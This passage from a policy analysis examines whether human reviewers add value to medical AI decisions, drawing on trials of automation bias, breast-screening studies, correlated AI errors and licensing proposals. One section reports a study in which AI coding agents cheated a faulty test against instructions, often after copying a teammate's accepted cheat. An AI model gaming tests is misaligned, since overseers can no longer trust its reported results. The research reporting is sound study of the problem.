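Utah decides when to reduce physician review largely by how often physicians agree with the software. Agreement can be measured immediately, while an injury may take months to appear. But agreement does not show what happened to the patient. The American College of Physicians made this point to the medical board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

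A physician and the software can both approve a dangerous renewal if neither has information about a new diagnosis. In the May results, physicians judged each case on the information that the software had gathered, so they could easily have missed the same problems. Automation bias could raise agreement further, and a reviewer who approved every recommendation would produce a 100% agreement rate. Asking physicians to decide before they see the software's recommendation would reduce that bias, but they would still lack the missing records.

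To measure the effect of advance physician review, Utah would need to compare similar patients whose renewals did and did not get it. When a group of medicines reaches the second stage, the state could keep advance review for a randomly chosen half of the requests and compare hospital stays and drug reactions over the following months. A cheaper but weaker option is a difference-in-differences study, which would compare the change in these outcomes for medicines that move to the second stage early with the change for medicines still under advance review.

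Determining whether the service helps patients overall requires a comparison with people who seek renewals in the usual way, including those who run out of medicine. The policy office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, so a service that makes some mistakes could still save lives. But the office acknowledges that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't, and about three months into the pilot it had no robust evidence of benefit.

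Either comparison would need many more patients than Doctronic has had. Reliably detecting a rise in serious harm from 0.5% to 1% would take about 4,700 patients in each group. Recruiting them would take about three years at the rate of requests from January to September, even if every request came from a different eligible patient. Utah could shorten this by combining its refill pilots or by measuring more common outcomes, such as missed doses and abnormal blood tests.

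## Experiments on what a human reviewer adds to an AI's decision

Experiments with known correct answers can measure how often reviewers catch an AI's errors and how often they wrongly override it, whereas Utah's agreement figures can't show how many dangerous renewals physicians stopped. If the AI performs the same after its reviewer leaves, removing the reviewer can add at most the harm that the reviewer was preventing. Most of the recent experiments tested doctors, usually on written cases rather than patients.

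### How often people follow wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI still follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

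Across all six cases, physicians with unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations contained errors in three of the cases. If the whole gap came from those three, the second group got about 62% of them right instead of about 90%, so the wrong advice led them to miss nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have made. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

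Errors that researchers write may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Physicians recorded an answer, saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their original answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them, or 35%.

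Physicians who thought that at least one of the AI's cited passages supported its wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support for the AI's. But the result casts some doubt on the common idea that having an AI show its sources makes it safe to review.

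When an AI is rarely wrong, accepting its errors does less damage overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of software that helps pathologists diagnose lung samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, the researchers attributed harm to adopting the AI's wrong answer, which is a tenth of the AI's errors but only 0.2% of all readings.

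*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the most alarming figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product sooner if it were wrong three times in ten. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experience helps than of how often radiologists defer to AI in practice.

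Doctors may also rely on AI less in a working clinic. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help before seeing a patient with notes from physicians who did not. They could not tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. However, this overall comparison cannot show what physicians did on the few occasions when the chatbot was badly wrong.

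### AI alone, people alone and both together

Most trials of medical AI compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. Someone deciding whether to drop a reviewer needs to compare doctors using AI with the AI alone. Doctors using AI often do better in one comparison and worse in the other.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. An AI good enough for lawmakers to consider leaving it unsupervised is likely to be better than people at its task.

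An experiment with radiologists helps explain the losses. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for some chest X-rays but not others. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, even though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

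This is compatible with the evidence of automation bias, because a reviewer can trust an AI too much on the cases it gets wrong and too little on the cases it gets right. Trusting it too much lowers the catch rate, and trusting it too little raises the rate of wrong overrides.

Trials with language models have mostly repeated the pattern that physicians using AI do no better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored 76%, against 74% for the rest, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, on treatment decisions, physicians improved with GPT-4 but took longer and still did not exceed the model alone (*Physician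 clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* summarises both). In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that working together again showed no automatic advantage over the AI alone.

A much stronger model has not changed this. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial in which 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six real cases that general physicians had sent to specialists for advice. They used conventional resources for two cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any tools they liked for two. Physicians did better when they had AI available, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. Plans that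 included those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's.

These trials differ somewhat from a human-review mandate. Physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial wrote their own plans, so a good recommendation was lost whenever they failed to copy it into them. Under a mandate, the AI's decision usually stands unless the reviewer changes it, so the trials may overstate how often reviewers wrongly override the AI. They may also overstate how often reviewers catch its errors, because a physician who has worked through a case is better placed to notice an error than one clearing a queue of finished decisions.

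### Measured rates in the reviewer formula

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to calculate both rates used in the formula. The table sorts the study's 736 decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the physician's first answer was right.

| Physician's first answer | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473, of which 467 ended right | 48, of which 31 ended right |
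| Wrong | 171, of which 110 ended right | 44, of which none ended right |

The AI's error rate was 92 in 736, or 12.5%. Treating the physician as its reviewer, the final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. It was wrong in 67 of the 644 where the AI was right, a wrong-override rate of 10.4%. The formula for the errors added by removing the reviewer then gives

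*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w* = 0.125 × 0.337 − 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ −0.049.

The physicians corrected about 42 of the AI's errors per 1,000 decisions and introduced about 91 of their own, so removing them would have prevented about 49 errors per 1,000. Chance is unlikely to explain why review increased errors overall. Even if the physicians had caught 43% of the AI's errors and wrongly overridden 8% of its correct decisions, roughly the most favourable rates the data allow, review would have added about 16 errors per 1,000.

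Physicians were nonetheless right more often with the AI (82.6%) than without it (70.8%), but the AI alone scored higher still, at 87.5%. A hospital that looked only at the physicians' scores would conclude that the partnership was working well.

The reviewers could be worth keeping if the AI were less accurate, or if its uncaught errors did much more harm than wrong overrides. With the same catch and override rates, reviewers would catch as many errors as they introduced if the AI were wrong about 24% of the time. Reviewers made about 2.2 wrong overrides for each error they caught, so, ignoring delay, review would reduce total harm if an uncaught error did more than 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong override. That is plausible for prescribing but less so for diagnosis, where replacing the right answer with a wrong one can be as dangerous as the AI's own mistake.

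The calculation should not be applied unchanged to other settings. The questions were exam-style, and the physicians had no patient information that the AI lacked. They also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them more inclined to keep their own. The AI used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model well behind the best available. In the same research, GPT-5 correctly answered about 93% of a larger set of similar questions, so its reviewers would have had fewer errors to catch.

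### What a weaker reviewer can still catch

A reviewer can correct some of an AI's errors without being more accurate than the AI overall. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were right only 71% of the time on their own, yet their first answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the AI would have been right 94% of the time, but the physicians did not know when to keep their own answer. When their first answer was also wrong, they never corrected the AI's error.

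The gap between doctors and AI can be much wider than this. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model act as a panel of physicians. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

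*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same system, describes how the cases were simulated. The physician or AI began with a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A separate language model with the full case file supplied only what was requested, and invented plausible results for tests the original doctors had never run. Another model graded the final diagnosis against the published one. Physicians who graded a sample of the diagnoses mostly agreed with that model's grades.

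This is strong evidence that the AI is better than a lone generalist at solving published puzzles, though Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would normally handle such patients. The study has no catch rate because no physician reviewed the AI's diagnoses. But the scores do limit what physicians like these could add as reviewers by solving the cases again. In 1,000 hard cases, the AI would be wrong in 170. If the physicians' successes were unrelated to the AI's, they would know the right answer in 36% of those 170 cases, or about 61. Even if they corrected all 61, they would improve on the AI only if they changed fewer than 61 of its 830 correct diagnoses, or about 7%, to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this to 10% of correct diagnoses, even though the gap in ability between them and the AI was much smaller. The physicians would probably know fewer than 61 of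 the answers, since cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

Reviewers are more likely to help when they check something other than the reasoning behind a decision. A nurse who could never have chosen the drug can notice that the dose is ten times too high, or that the record belongs to another patient. A family doctor may know about a blood test that the software never received. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists became more accurate when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. As AI improves, a reviewer who only repeats its work adds less, but one with separate information can still be useful. That advantage also shrinks if developers give the software the same information.

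### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

The best evidence from real patients comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to that arrangement or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. About 90% of examinations therefore went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The readers could also see the AI's findings, so the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had.

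Radiologists using the AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women are diagnosed with cancer after developing symptoms between screenings, since readers missed many of those cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rate of these interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to establish that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

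The published percentages imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with two readers and 1.6 with the AI. Given those numbers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. Screening with the AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared in the following interval. Many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel is more confident of a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

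MASAI supports replacing the second reader with AI for most women, but it does not show that the remaining reader is unnecessary. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing that by having the AI and two radiologists assess the same mammograms. The AI alone detected 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. One radiologist with the AI detected 4% more than the two radiologists. The human reader therefore seems to have added some detections, though perhaps not many.

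Another estimate of what the last reader adds comes from a separate, retrospective study of the software version used in the MASAI trial. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, so about 13% would have gone unnoticed if nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the same cancers, which would halve the number missed. One software update can therefore substantially reduce what the last reader contributes, and a law that fixes the number of readers will not account for that.

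### Loss of skill

All of these experiments measured reviewers whose skills came from years of doing the work themselves. A Polish study suggests that those skills can fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

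The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. It also covered only a few months on either side, so it cannot show whether the decline continued. If the catch rate of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, they would catch 27% of the AI's errors instead of 34%. A catch rate measured when an AI is introduced could therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers will catch some years later.

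Skill loss makes both keeping and dropping the human reviewer less attractive. A reviewer who no longer does the work provides less protection than the original tests suggested. Dropping the reviewer would presumably speed up the loss, and a hospital that later found a fault in the software might have nobody competent to take over.

### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that weak human review can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. That person can also be blamed for failures instead of the officials who chose the software. Michigan's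 investigators, who relied on the same faulty rule about wages as their software, fit his description well.

Green worries that requiring human review may lead lawmakers to accept a less accurate AI. Suppose they would let an AI act alone only if it were wrong in 1% of cases, but would accept one that is wrong in 5% if humans review its decisions, because they expect reviewers to catch nine errors in ten. They would then expect 0.5% of final decisions to be wrong. If reviewers catch only 34% of the errors, 3.3% of decisions will be wrong, even before counting correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override, so the public would have been safer with the stricter standard and no reviewer.

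The experiments since 2022 support the first half of Green's argument better than the second. They show repeatedly that reviewers miss errors, but they do not test whether legislators would have insisted on better software without a review rule. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. He did not propose simply removing the reviewers.

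### Time, training and the choice of cases

Defenders of review can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested people who were new to the system and had little stake in the outcome. Reviewers might do much better with more time, proper training and fewer, better-chosen cases, though the evidence for each of these is uneven.

Extra time may help, since physicians in Goh and colleagues' second trial improved while spending longer on each case. But in Wu and colleagues' trial, physicians who exchanged more messages with the AI did not write better plans. The evidence on training is also mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from AI after being trained to use it, yet physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to AI errors after the 20-hour course. Some errors are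 hard for anyone to check, and training cannot fully solve that problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Limiting human review to selected cases looks more promising. MASAI used second readers only for the most suspicious mammograms, with no detectable loss. Chanda and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the same idea. If physicians could have overruled the AI only when they judged that none of its cited passages supported its answer, they would have caught 23 of the 31 errors they caught in the study, but made 33 to 39 wrong overrides instead of 67. Review would then have added about 14 to 22 net errors per 1,000 decisions rather than 49, and would have been worthwhile if an uncaught error did more than about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong override. Nobody has tried this rule on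 new cases, and it would prevent physicians from correcting an error that came with a convincing citation.

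## Which findings about people carry over to AI

Most studies of relaxed professional rules found little measurable harm. How far that result applies to AI depends on whether the conditions behind it still hold when software works without a reviewer. Software differs from people in some ways that make the studies understate the harm from dropping human review, some that make them overstate it, and a few that could work in either direction.

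### The safeguards that stayed in place

Governments that relaxed one rule usually kept several others in place. Nurse practitioners who gained full practice authority, for example, still had graduate degrees, employers and licences, and injured patients could still sue them.

When safeguards overlap, removing one reveals little about how many mistakes it would stop on its own. Suppose four safeguards each stop half of the dangerous mistakes that reach them. Out of 1,600 mistakes, 100 get past all four. Without one of the safeguards, 200 get through, so removing it adds 100. If it had been the only safeguard, removing it would have added 800. Using the first result to estimate the second would understate the number of added mistakes by a factor of eight.

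An AI may have several other safeguards or almost none. Doctronic's prescription renewal software in Utah works from a limited drug list and passes doubtful requests to a physician. But the doctor who first prescribed the drug may never learn of the renewal, because the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Other clinics can look up the renewal in the patient's drug history, so another doctor could still notice a problem.

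### How similar the newcomers were

People who skipped a requirement mostly came from the same population as those who met it. Many of the first emergency-licensed teachers, for example, had already been trying to qualify. AI differs much more from the workers it replaces. It can be more accurate than them on average and still fail in unfamiliar ways.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, and a commercial product called Doctorina did so in 82%. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, but four general-purpose models from other companies also scored higher than the physicians, at 67% to 79%. If software is this much more accurate than physicians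 on real patients, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch, and removing the reviewer would do less harm than studies of nurse practitioners suggest.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 harder, real cases, nearly all with medical images. Experts had chosen each case because it contained a feature likely to mislead software, and the best systems passed only 8. Six of the patients appeared twice, once with multiple-choice answers and once with an open question, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other. Some of these reversals may be chance, since two runs of Doctorina on the same consultations also differed about 15% of the time in whether the diagnosis was right. Whether the cause is format or chance, one good exam result is weaker evidence about an AI than about a person.

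In the 32 cases, the AI systems gave wrong answers fluently and without expressing doubt, though these cases cannot show how often AI fails with ordinary patients. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 clinicians raised this concern. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows in a missed question or an uncertain voice. Emergency nurse practitioners also seem to have recognised many of their most dangerous cases and admitted those patients. If an AI cannot detect when a case is beyond its ability, studies of people who can do so understate the value of having a reviewer for AI. Doctronic's software, however, has so far escalated cases too often.

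### Errors with a common cause

Studies of professionals mostly capture unrelated mistakes by different people, such as one nurse practitioner misreading a chart and another misjudging a dose. Copies of one AI system, by contrast, can all make the same mistake.

Suppose 10,000 patients each face an independent 1% chance of a wrong decision. About 100 decisions will be wrong, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10. If instead the software has a 1% chance of containing a defect that makes every decision wrong, the average is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 10,000. A researcher who followed 20 unrelated systems of this kind would have an 82% chance of seeing no errors, and might conclude that none of them needed a reviewer.

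A fault that affects every decision would show up in the first few tests, but testing is more likely to miss one that affects only an unusual kind of case. If 1 patient in 500 takes a particular pair of drugs, a test on 250 patients has a 61% chance of including no one who takes both. Software that mishandled that pair would make about 2,000 wrong decisions if it were then used for a million patients.

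Review can also prevent more mistakes when they share a cause, because the first catch can prevent all the rest if someone traces the fault and stops the software. Catching an independent mistake does nothing about the next one. At the 34% catch rate from the dermatology experiment, a reviewer who checked every decision would make the first catch at about the third wrong decision, on average, and one who checked a random 5% would make it at about the fifty-ninth. Evidence about scattered human mistakes therefore understates what review of AI can achieve, but a small sample provides most of the extra benefit if someone reads it promptly. If reviewers read the sample only at the end of the month, all 10,000 decisions may already have taken effect.

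People share errors too, because colleagues learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A reviewer may make the same error as the software and so miss it, as Michigan's staff did when they averaged wages.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting an AI. In their invented example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the two made errors independently, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), so they fail together about twice as often as they would by chance. The clinician is still right in 80% of the cases that the AI gets wrong (6.0 ÷ 7.5). A reviewer who solved each case separately could catch at most that share of the AI's errors, and the experiments on human review show that reviewers often fail to act on what they know.

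Real physicians could catch fewer of an AI's errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases and five language models that are now old. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. The newer systems in Nkansah and colleagues' study all got the same 8 of 150 cases wrong, and in 7 of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, and a case that everyone gets wrong may have a faulty answer key. But as AI improves, a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones that people also make.

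### AI reviewers and AI teammates

If a company replaced the human reviewer with a second AI, the second AI's errors would probably overlap more with the first's than a person's would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Zöller and colleagues found that models shared wrong diagnoses with each other more often than with physicians. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems that Sharma and colleagues tested missed the second fracture.

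Extra copies of one model add even less. If the errors of *N* copies have correlation *ρ*, the copies are worth about

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 in forecasting experiments, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Some of this overlap may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. Hard questions would make human reviewers less useful too.

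AI agents can also copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to cheat to pass it. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

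Review only partly prevented cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would stop agents from copying it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat.

The copying was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. The tasks were also all in programming. Misconduct can't spread this way in software that handles each patient separately, without a shared record. Where agents do build on each other's work, evidence about professionals who lost a supervisor probably understates the risk, although people also copy their colleagues.

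### Speed, liability and new versions

Newly independent professionals each treat a limited number of patients, so regulators have time to notice if standards fall. Software, however, can reach every clinic that uses it on the day of its release. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help. Health systems apply algorithms of this kind to about 200 million Americans. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need, so it selected 17.7% of Black patients, when a corrected version would have selected 46.5%. Unless regulators limit how many patients the software reaches at first, a single mistake like this can spread further than studies of people would suggest.

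Professionals have a reason to be careful even when nobody checks their work, because they may have to pay damages. For AI, it is often unclear who would pay, as Mello warned about Utah's pilot. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that when a chatbot writes a contract, it is hard to know whether to hold the user or the developer responsible. As long as liability is this uncertain, studies of nurse practitioners, whom patients can sue, understate the harm of dropping review for AI.

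Clear liability could reverse this, because a large company can pay more than an individual and gains more from fixing a fault that affects every copy. But shared errors are hard to insure against. If each wrong decision costs $50,000 in damages, 100 scattered errors cost $5 million, which an insurer can plan for. If a shared fault causes 10,000 errors at once, they cost $500 million, which could bankrupt the developer and leave patients without compensation.

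Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. A nurse practitioner's skills change slowly, but a developer may replace a model within months. The new version is usually better, so old results may overstate the harm from dropping review. But Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can improve on average while its remaining errors shift towards cases that clinicians also get wrong, which makes clinicians less useful as reviewers.

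They want hospitals to repeat the overlap audit after any material change, which would be hard. They suggest rejecting an AI if it and the clinicians fail together more than 1.2 times as often as chance predicts. At the error rates in their example, even an AI whose errors were fully independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Even an unchanged model can perform worse in a new hospital than in its developer's tests. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found a score of 0.63.

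### Testing and repairing software

Testers can give software the same case twice and get two fresh decisions, which they cannot do with a nurse practitioner. Nkansah and colleagues used repeated runs to find that Doctorina's results varied. Tests of software can also be much larger. A clinician who saw 20 patients a day, 225 days a year, would need almost seven years to treat 30,000 people, roughly the number required to show that a serious error happens less than once in 10,000 cases. Software could work through that many stored cases in days, and repeat the test after every update. Experts would still have to establish the right answers, and stored cases cannot show how patients would have fared after a different decision.

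Developers can also record every decision an AI makes. Researchers had to telephone practices in Florida to find out what unsupervised nurse practitioners were doing, whereas Sharma and colleagues saved all 224 of their AI conversations for others to replay. Complete records let investigators find everyone a fault has affected, but they prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. Michigan re-examined its fraud findings only after penalising thousands of people. An AI's written reasoning may also leave out the real cause of its decision.

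Faults in AI can also be corrected much faster than human errors. If many clinicians misuse a drug, each has to change a habit, but a developer can correct every copy of a program with one update. If a fault causes 20 wrong decisions a day, repairing it after three days limits the total to 60, while repairing it after a year allows 7,300. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, so rerunning the old tests before each release is worthwhile.

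Because of these advantages, dropping review of AI does less harm than the evidence about people suggests, as long as someone runs the tests, reads the records and has the authority to stop the software.

| How AI differs from the professionals studied | Evidence about people is likely to | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| It may have fewer other safeguards | Understate the cost of dropping review | Entry tests, limited tasks, escalation to a person |
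| It may be more accurate on average | Overstate it | Unfamiliar errors made with confidence |
| Its errors can share a cause | Understate it | Prompt sampling and the power to stop the software |
| It reaches many people quickly | Understate it | A limit on early use |
| It is often unclear who pays for harm | Understate it | Clear liability and enough insurance |
| New versions replace it often | Do either | Fresh tests after each change |
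| Developers can retest, log and repair it | Overstate it | Failure to use these advantages |

### Extending deregulation to AI

Some reformers argue directly from the history of the professions. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft state law from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would license companies to provide medical care through AI, in some cases with no person reviewing each decision. The institute argues that nurse practitioners and physician assistants also advanced through supervised practice and continuous improvement. The bill would create a two-year provisional licence, require insurance comparable to malpractice cover, and preserve patients' right to human review.

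These provisions restore several of the safeguards that nurse practitioners kept. The bill is weaker on shared errors and liability. It would cap some damages for companies with provisional licences and protect those that substantially comply with the rules, so liability would be lowest while the software is least understood. The new licensing board would also need a two-thirds majority to adopt any rule restricting what AI may do. Four of its 11 members could block a new limit, even after a fault had appeared in several systems. The institute wants the supermajority to stop professions from protecting their own business. That concern is reasonable, but the supermajority would also slow the response to a real danger.

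In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and Khosla (2026) go further and argue that human review is likely to make care worse. They expect AI alone to outperform both physicians and physicians using AI at five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease. Khosla is a venture capitalist who invests in AI, but many of the experiments on human review support the claim about average accuracy. That claim does not settle how to handle rare shared faults, so a hospital could accept the whole argument and still have physicians check a sample of decisions, with the power to halt the software.

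Other critics of licensing focus on workers. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, argues that existing evidence does not support the claim that licences keep out low-quality providers. This conclusion is too broad for dangerous work, since early midwife licensing appears to have reduced mothers' deaths. The R Street Institute wants private certification to replace licences so that people who lose jobs to AI can find new ones sooner. Both arguments concern people entering an occupation, so neither supports leaving AI unreviewed.

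### Licensing AI like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes giving AI the safeguards that apply to human clinicians. An AI would first pass tests of specific skills, then work under supervision in selected hospitals, in a kind of residency. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. Regulators would retest it every year and could suspend it, according to a summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for higher-risk tasks, and developers for the lower-risk tasks that the AI did more independently.

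Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026. To get a licence, an AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then complete a supervised period. Bergman told Penn LDI that the licence would last a year or two and that a new federal office would set the standards.

Licensing addresses the missing safeguards and the unclear liability better than the reformers' bill. The exam is its weakest part. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman himself writes that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because models can excel at test questions and still be unreliable in practice. The supervised period is a better test, but with only a few hundred patients, it could easily miss a fault that affects 1 in 500. Annual retesting is also too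 slow for a model that changes every few months, so a major update would need to end the licence or trigger new tests.

It would also be hard to decide who holds an AI's licence. A human licence belongs to one person, but one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third add further software. An editorial published with Bressman's article, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and questioned who would be responsible and whether regulators would have the expertise.

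### Keeping physicians in charge

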